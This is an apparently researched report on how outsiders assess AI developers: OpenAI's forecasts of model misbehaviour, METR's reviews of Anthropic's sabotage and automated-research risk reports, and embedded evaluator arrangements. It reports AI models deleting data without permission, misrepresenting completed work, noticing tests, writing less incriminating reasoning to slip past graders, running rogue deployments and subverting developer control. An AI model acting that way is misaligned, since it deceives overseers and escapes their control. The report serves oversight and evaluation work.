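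One model name can cover two systems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on that August's updates, ChatGPT users received a new version of the model GPT-5.6 Sol while users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, kept the July version. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the new version gave acceptable answers 90.1 per cent of the time, compared with 96.7 per cent for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. But live trials, the document reports, showed no increase in bad answers. Both results could be right, because the test uses deliberately hard conversations that few users have.

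### What happened to the next forecasts

The value of this method depends on checking the forecasts against real use, which OpenAI did not manage for its next model, GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 answers would break OpenAI's harassment policy. By the time GPT-5.6 was ready in July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with real use.

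OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the same new simulation. The harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, which is 85 per cent lower than the figure in the earlier report, so most of that apparent fall must come from the change in method. An outside assessor could prevent such misleading comparisons by insisting that the developer keep the old simulation and grader and run them alongside the new ones for at least one release.

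Two forbidden-content categories did change significantly in that comparison. Disallowed sexual content rose by about 40 per cent, and bad responses on mental health fell by about 40 per cent. OpenAI used a lenient test that can flag up to one in ten unchanged categories by chance, so one of these changes could easily be noise.

### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they change files, call other programs and send messages. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is supposed to predict. But it is rarely possible to rebuild every file and server as it was during the original task.

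OpenAI's solution is to have another AI model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex. They gave the simulator a copy of the code from the time of the task, a record of the original run, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared the real and simulated versions of each task and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. However, the researchers had refined the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might do better.

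In a later forecast of this kind, the simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model, which provides a rough check on the forecast.

The next simulation, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gave the opposite result. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted the same 54,218 internal coding tasks, and the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious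 flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but the exclusion would miss tasks on which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

Ordinary chats seem much easier to simulate convincingly. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test or real use. It labelled almost all of the artificial tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of the real chats and about 5 per cent of the simulated ones.

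### Whether outsiders can do this with public chats

Researchers without access to ChatGPT's records can run the same procedure on a public collection of conversations. The best known, WildChat, contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five recent OpenAI models each write a new final answer to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with OpenAI's private figures.

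For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of about 11. That is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. The method also detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, though none of the old chats had shown it.

An estimate that is off by a factor of three can still separate a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 answers from one that occurs five times. But most rates change by less than a factor of three between models, so the method is much worse at showing whether an update has helped. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Estimates from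 recent private conversations were more accurate, with an average error of 1.75-fold compared with 2.44-fold for WildChat.

OpenAI's grader normally reads the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense because a confident answer gives no sign of uncertainty in the reasoning behind it.

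The predictions were weakest for agentic behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll report 37-fold larger errors for agentic misbehaviour, based on six categories such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. This figure cannot be on the same scale as the 3.6-fold average, because the six are among only eight misalignment categories and the smallest possible error on that scale is 1, so their average could be at most about 4.5. Sheahan and Carroll call the larger figures "raw" errors, which may mean that a few near-zero counts inflated them. A separate statistical comparison found significantly worse predictions for the agentic categories, so the weakness is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

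These private rates came from ChatGPT, where long agentic tasks are uncommon. WildChat would probably be even worse at predicting what a coding agent does inside a company. It may also work better for OpenAI's models than for other companies', because all its conversations began with ChatGPT.

### Agreement with Anthropic's rankings

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They collected answers to 10,000 of its prompts from 15 models made by four developers, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which an AI invents long scenarios designed to draw out deception, sabotage and other serious misconduct. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

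Ordinary chats and invented crises surprisingly give nearly the same ranking, even though about two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contained no more than two messages from the user and 3 per cent contained only a greeting. One explanation is that good behaviour is a general trait, so a model that is careful in small matters is also careful when much is at stake. If so, outsiders could learn something about serious risks from cheap tests on public chats.

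The other explanation is that common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, largely determine Petri's overall score. The two methods would then agree because both measure general quality, and neither ranking would be good evidence about rare, serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. This one seems more likely, because many WildChat conversations give a model little chance to do anything seriously wrong. Developers also tend to improve many things in each release, which would make almost any two measures of quality agree. Researchers could test this by splitting Petri's results into ordinary and serious faults, then checking which the WildChat ranking predicts.

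The judge may also have favoured its own maker's models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with a different judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But that judge, o3, was also an OpenAI model and could share the bias, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

### What the AI graders can miss

In all these comparisons, an AI grader decided which answers were bad, and OpenAI used the same grader for the forecast and for the check after release. This makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all harassment, the forecast and the measured rate can both be 30 per 100,000 while the true rate is 60. A successful forecast shows that OpenAI can predict what its grader will flag, but people have to check separately whether the grader is right.

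False alarms matter most for rare behaviours such as self-harm, where GPT-5.4's measured rate was 3.7 per 100,000. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, more than half of the flags counted in that rate would be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours and that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than the others.

Removing personal details can also cause grading errors. OpenAI suspected that this had caused false alarms about fabricated facts in its GPT-5.5 forecasts, perhaps because an answer no longer matches the conversation once software has removed a name or date. On OpenAI's difficult prompts, an apparent worsening on hateful content came from requests to translate offensive text, which the company's policies allow.

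OpenAI has published some error rates for the monitor it uses on its staff's coding agents. In repeated runs, the monitor caught 21 real transcripts that people had labelled as serious 97.6 per cent of the time, and 63 borderline ones 69 per cent of the time. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, the researchers removed each known kind from the monitor's instructions in turn. The monitor still rated 95 per cent of the serious cases as at least moderately bad, but fewer than half as serious. Human reviewers mainly read the cases rated serious, so they would probably have missed many of the others. OpenAI was developing further checks to catch them.

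People could find false alarms with fairly little work by regrading the flagged answers. Finding missed cases is much harder. If a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 answers and the grader misses half of them, a person would have to read about 20,000 unflagged answers to find one. An assessor could reduce the work by using a second grader, from another developer, that flags answers more readily to select which ones people read, or by planting known examples and counting how many the first grader catches.

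Graders that read a model's reasoning may also become less effective as models change. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. The measured rate of deception could therefore fall even if the model deceived people just as often. An assessor who kept grading part of each sample without the reasoning could check whether the rates measured with and without it were diverging.

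### Missing conversations and access to the records

OpenAI's 1.3 million conversations came only from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, Codex, products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode for conversations that users do not want kept. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about a law firm that uploads contracts, or a company whose agent handles customer refunds. People may also save their most sensitive questions for the modes that the study left out.

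According to OpenAI, the method also cannot assess behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the imbalance, as Angell and colleagues did for single prompts. Difficult tests would still be needed for dangers that have never come up in ordinary use.

OpenAI ran all these studies itself, on data it cannot publish. It deserves credit for registering its forecasts publicly, reporting the failed hypothesis, and disclosing mistakes that favoured its own method. But outside readers cannot confirm which conversations it sampled or how accurately it graded them. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to test more public collections of chats against their private data, especially collections that include long tasks with tools. Outsiders could then work without private records,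 though they would still have to trust the developer's report of how well each collection predicts real use.

A more direct arrangement would let an outside assessor design the measurement without reading the conversations. The assessor would choose the sampling rule, supply the grading instructions and a set of planted examples, and receive only the counts. The developer would run everything on its own computers. The assessor could address the largest gaps in the published studies by asking for separate rates for business accounts and agents, if the contracts with those customers allowed it. People with permission to read a small number of conversations would still have to check the grader.

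The developer could still leave out embarrassing records before the count. Outsiders can roughly check for this by running public chats, such as those in WildChat, through the same model at any time. If the developer reported 10 cases of a behaviour per 100,000, a WildChat estimate of 20 would not suggest that records were missing. An estimate of 500 would differ by far more than Sheahan and Carroll's usual errors, and the assessor would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

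## Outside reviews of developers' risk reports and staff surveys

Nobody can measure the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened, so a company that says its AI is unlikely to contribute to one has to make a written argument. The argument draws on test results, experience with earlier models, the strength of the company's safeguards and the opinions of its staff. An outside reviewer can then check whether the argument holds, sometimes using unpublished material.

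Anthropic publishes these arguments as risk reports. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under its current safety policy. The company planned to issue one every three to six months, covering all its models, including any that only its staff use. METR has reviewed sections of these reports and two earlier reports on single risks. It grades each major claim on whether the reasoning supports it, whether Anthropic has presented enough evidence clearly, and whether METR agrees. It grades these separately because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

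### Two reviews of sabotage risk

The earliest review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, appeared in October 2025. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that help bring about a later catastrophe, for example by tampering with safety research. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

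METR read the unredacted report and a draft of an internal Anthropic review. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its own assessment would depend on. One was that training had not taught the model to make its written reasoning look more innocent than it was. This mattered because Anthropic was using that reasoning as evidence about the model's goals. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

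METR agreed that the risk was very low. It agreed fully with 14 of the 16 claims it graded and mostly with the other two. Its main doubt was whether Anthropic could rule out bad habits so simple that the model would not need to reason about them in writing. METR listed 23 problems in an earlier draft and 12 in the final version, some of which were new.

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) addressed the same danger for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed with the overall conclusion, but it fully accepted only 10 of 15 claims. It was uncertain about one of the most important claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

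Anthropic's private answers led METR to drop or soften some objections. They also revealed methodological problems in an experiment that tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The experiment had probably overstated the model's skill, so METR became slightly less worried about its result. The problems also made METR slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

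METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It also objected to Anthropic's use of a small employee survey as its main evidence for the limits of what the model could do alone.

### The survey of 16 employees

That survey was central to the next review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. The review concerned the danger that AI could take over research and development. In its February report, Anthropic said that very rapid technical progress could upset the balance of power within and between nations, and that the result could be catastrophic if the AI also had dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low".

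Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it concluded that the model could not automate those either. It considered the risk low without full automation.

METR thought the proxy was probably good but wanted Anthropic to argue for it. METR also said that AI could be dangerous without full automation. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

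The claim about entry-level researchers rested mainly on the survey, because most of Anthropic's tests of independent work had become too easy to be informative. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

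The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People would have chosen it whether they put the chance at 40 per cent or at one in a thousand, so even a unanimous result from 16 people could not show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction.

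Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. According to METR, an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one did not answer.

The wording may have influenced people too. The survey's title named the safety level at issue, and its opening lines told employees that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached it. The table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could steer people towards lower answers and recommended neutral wording.

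METR considered the sample size a lesser problem. If Anthropic had picked 16 people at random and all had agreed, as many as 17 per cent of its staff could still have disagreed, by the same calculation as the rule of three. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but it would not correct a mistaken impression of the model shared by most staff.

### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

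METR's doubts about such surveys came partly from its own research. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

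One likely reason is that a programmer does each task only once, so they can't compare how long it takes with AI and without it. The minutes spent waiting for the AI and checking or repairing its work are also easier to forget than a page of code that appears in seconds. A task can also feel shorter because it took less effort.

METR did not find the earlier slowdown again in a follow-up it reported in February 2026. Tasks took about 18 per cent less time with AI for programmers who had been in the first trial and 4 per cent less for new recruits, though both results were statistically compatible with no effect. METR thought the results probably understated the benefit, because some programmers refused to work without AI and others held back tasks for which they especially wanted it. Randomised trials are the best check on people's impressions, but they become harder to run as AI becomes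 more useful.

The programmers in the first trial overestimated how much AI helped them. Employees who made the same mistake would have overrated Opus 4.6 and made Anthropic's survey too alarming, which weakens the trial as an argument against the survey. METR's broader point was that people judge these things badly. It was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could guess the most it could do with better tools, and those guesses could be too high or too low.

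More recent staff estimates have been much larger. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic employees said in informal polls in October 2026 that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the employees were right, research as a whole would speed up much less. If a 100-day project consists of 50 days of a researcher's own work and 50 days of waiting for computers, doing the researcher's part 12 times faster shortens the project to about 54 days, which is less than twice as fast.

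### How METR agreed with a conclusion it found unsupported

METR agreed with the February report that the risk was very low, but concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the model's months of public use without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

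METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to state that the survey question was about "modest" improvements. These changes would make the report's account of the survey accurate, but fixing the question would require a new survey.

Public use helped METR reach its conclusions in both March and May, but a reviewer has no such evidence for a model that a company hasn't released, so flaws in the company's own argument matter more. Anthropic's August report covered one such model, Model 2, which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in those of earlier models because its most concrete tests no longer registered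 improvements.

### The early-warning threshold

For its review of the August report's section on automated research, METR saw a private version and extensive other unpublished data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

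Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated that threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the updated threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. This second way addresses METR's objection that AI could be dangerous without full automation, though Anthropic may not have adopted it for that reason.

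METR's two judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. By Anthropic's account of the threat, faster research would lead to catastrophe only if something else also went wrong, such as an upset in the balance of power or an AI pursuing dangerous goals. Suppose there was a 50 per cent chance that the models had crossed the threshold, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if they had. The risk by this route would be 0.5 per cent. If it were certain that they had crossed it, the risk would still be only 1 per cent, but Anthropic would have much more reason to strengthen its precautions before the next models arrived.

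Anthropic described the acceleration differently in public and in private. According to Brinsa, it acknowledged in the public report that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

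The public wording, "less than two", was accurate for an estimate of 1.97, but a reader could as easily have imagined 1.3. It also left out the uncertainty. If an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.2, there would be about a 44 per cent chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's view that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations also leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a criticism that required access to the private report.

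On November 10, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The review may not have prompted the decision, because Anthropic had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR had published its own measurement of research speed at Anthropic alongside the review. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on that study, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

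### What repeated review can and cannot catch

Successive reviews have left a public record of how Anthropic's claims changed and how quickly the grounds for reassurance were disappearing, which a single review could not have shown. In its 2025 report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. In February 2026, it considered its best model far from able to automate research. By November, it had determined that it had met a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress.

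It is harder to tell how well METR would detect a report that was wrong about the overall danger. In its reviews of October 2025 and of March, May and November 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low or very low. If the risk really was low each time, reviewers who could never spot a false conclusion would have the same record. METR did find smaller errors, and in May it publicly rejected the reasoning behind a conclusion it shared. Researchers could estimate its detection rate, which is still unknown, by planting mistakes in draft risk reports, much as they plant faults in models to test auditors.

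These reviews also depend on the developer's honesty. When METR published the 2025 review, it said that its practices would not work against a developer trying to manipulate the process. It had wanted to compare Anthropic's answers to the checklist with the accounts of employees who had not seen them. It managed to interview only one such employee, and found no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing used for successive models.

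Anthropic has also had some control over what METR publishes. It could have vetoed the May review and a lighter October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which relied solely on the company's internal report. It neither vetoed nor redacted either one. During the May review, Anthropic let METR say publicly that the work was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if no review had appeared. For the November review, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything redacted. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published alongside the November review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

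Reviews also take time. METR began the May review on March 6, and the review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by the time METR finished. The November review appeared almost four months after the date it assessed. If Anthropic's research was by then moving at twice its former speed, Anthropic made about as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in eight months.

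## Assessors working inside AI companies

A reviewer who works from documents can check only what a company has written down and agreed to share. For its first review of an Anthropic sabotage report, METR (2025) had internal papers, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An assessor embedded in the company can also ask for the data behind a claim and question the people who collected it.

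Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for some of the worst risks, because the company's staff may already have been using the model for months. Apollo's example is an attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, much earlier in development. Safety also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of its models and how people respond to alarms, and testing the model alone reveals neither. Apollo was preparing to do embedded work itself, so it had an interest in this argument, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

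### The Frontier Risk Report

In late 2025, METR (2025) announced a plan to assess each AI company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. It first tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which unpublished facts could appear in public. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval.

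The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, regardless of what the companies were releasing. A review that starts only when a product is released would miss a model that only a company's own staff use. Assessments on fixed dates can also miss such models if the assessments are far apart. For example, if a one-month assessment began every nine months, a model that staff used for four months would have about a 56 per cent chance of overlapping with one.

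METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means for one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected this reassurance to weaken substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

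Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst record had left, the public would have read about the other four without learning that a fifth had taken part. There is no sign that this happened, but the arrangement would have hidden it.

The companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that because it needed the companies' cooperation, it challenged relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These choices may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but they mean that a customer cannot use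 the report to choose the safest of the four.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large exercise examined a single company in more depth, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews, and its work was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. Over that period, this staffing amounts to roughly half a year's work for one person.

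Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staffing data, its own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

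The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen before and since October 2025. It could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to them.

Bot Mutiny reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) put the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

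The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Across other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, below the interval. METR suggested this could be because earlier figures for Anthropic were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

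A single large advance can also look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. If scores normally rise by 15 points a year and one new model adds another 14, that year's gain would be 29 points, but the next year's would return to 15. Scores on the newest unreleased models showed that the rapid rise had continued after the jump, which made a lasting change look more likely. When dprkay redrew the published graph, a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted the data well. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase.

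Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that neither 1.3 times nor 3 times as fast would have surprised them. They based this judgement partly on evidence the public cannot see. The published scores alone are much stronger evidence that Anthropic sped up than that its pace doubled.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the finding more simply, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether an answer is right, and METR was unsure how far the gains carried over to less clearly defined work. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure.

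### How much of the increase came from AI

Anthropic could have sped up because it hired more researchers, used more computing power or had several good ideas at once. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the faster pace, perhaps about 80 per cent, by October 2026.

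The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, and METR attached substantial uncertainty to it. On a simple reading, scores were rising at 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9, and AI accounted for about 0.7 of that increase. Without AI, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The interviews supported more than one explanation for the increase. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the increase came from AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

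Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the increase to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted version. She used the public findings to estimate how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall pace.

Models improve through better methods and more computing power. Cotra reasons that if only the methods improve faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Her simple model gives the two equal weight, so labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find, and notes that this is close to the 12-fold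 speed-up in Anthropic's staff polls.

The match is encouraging but does not show that METR was right about the cause. Cotra's answer depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured well. In her model, researchers must work about six times as fast for methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, but four times would be enough if labour mattered twice as much as experiments. The staff polls are also weak evidence.

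### What Anthropic removed

Although Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR quotes Anthropic as saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is a serious one if the evidence shows how to do AI research faster, because publishing it could increase the danger METR was studying. But outsiders cannot tell whether every redaction was necessary for that purpose. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than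 would be ideal."

Much of the redacted evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert who saw the same material might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also cancelled part of the planned study midway. This was METR's check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The cancellation shows that the company could remove a question from the study, but it is not evidence that the answer was embarrassing, because METR had not yet reached a conclusion. Removing a question limits the assessor more than a redaction does, because it keeps the answer from the assessor as well as the public.

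### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, near the end of METR's study, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement that gives a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

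A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has its own subject and terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Research-speed study: internal data and interviews. New arrangement: employee-like access | Selected models, data and records for each assessor |
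| Scope | Research speed, then wider risk assessments | A separate subject for each assessor |
| Duration | Eleven weeks for the study; the new arrangement is ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce; four months for Apollo |
| Payment | None, but free use of AI models | None for METR or Transluce; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Staff testimony | METR published some remarks from interviews | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
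| Redaction | Any non-public information in the study; narrower rights in the new arrangement | Confidential information; Transluce also cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Delay | METR published the study a week after finishing work on site | OpenAI may request a delay before publication |

The rule on staff testimony could greatly affect what an assessor can publish. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds logs that prove it. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the statement formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours or misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI block true testimony about events that nobody recorded.

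Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out other restrictions. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

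Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can publish results only on released models. If it finds a serious problem in the internal model, the committee will learn about it and the public will not. This restriction removes much of the public benefit of working inside the company, since outsiders can already test released models.

### Four subjects at OpenAI

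Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months to study subversion, in which a model secretly works against its developer's attempts to control it. The team will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened while OpenAI's staff were using the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If all six work full-time, the project will take nearly four times as much labour as METR's study at Anthropic.

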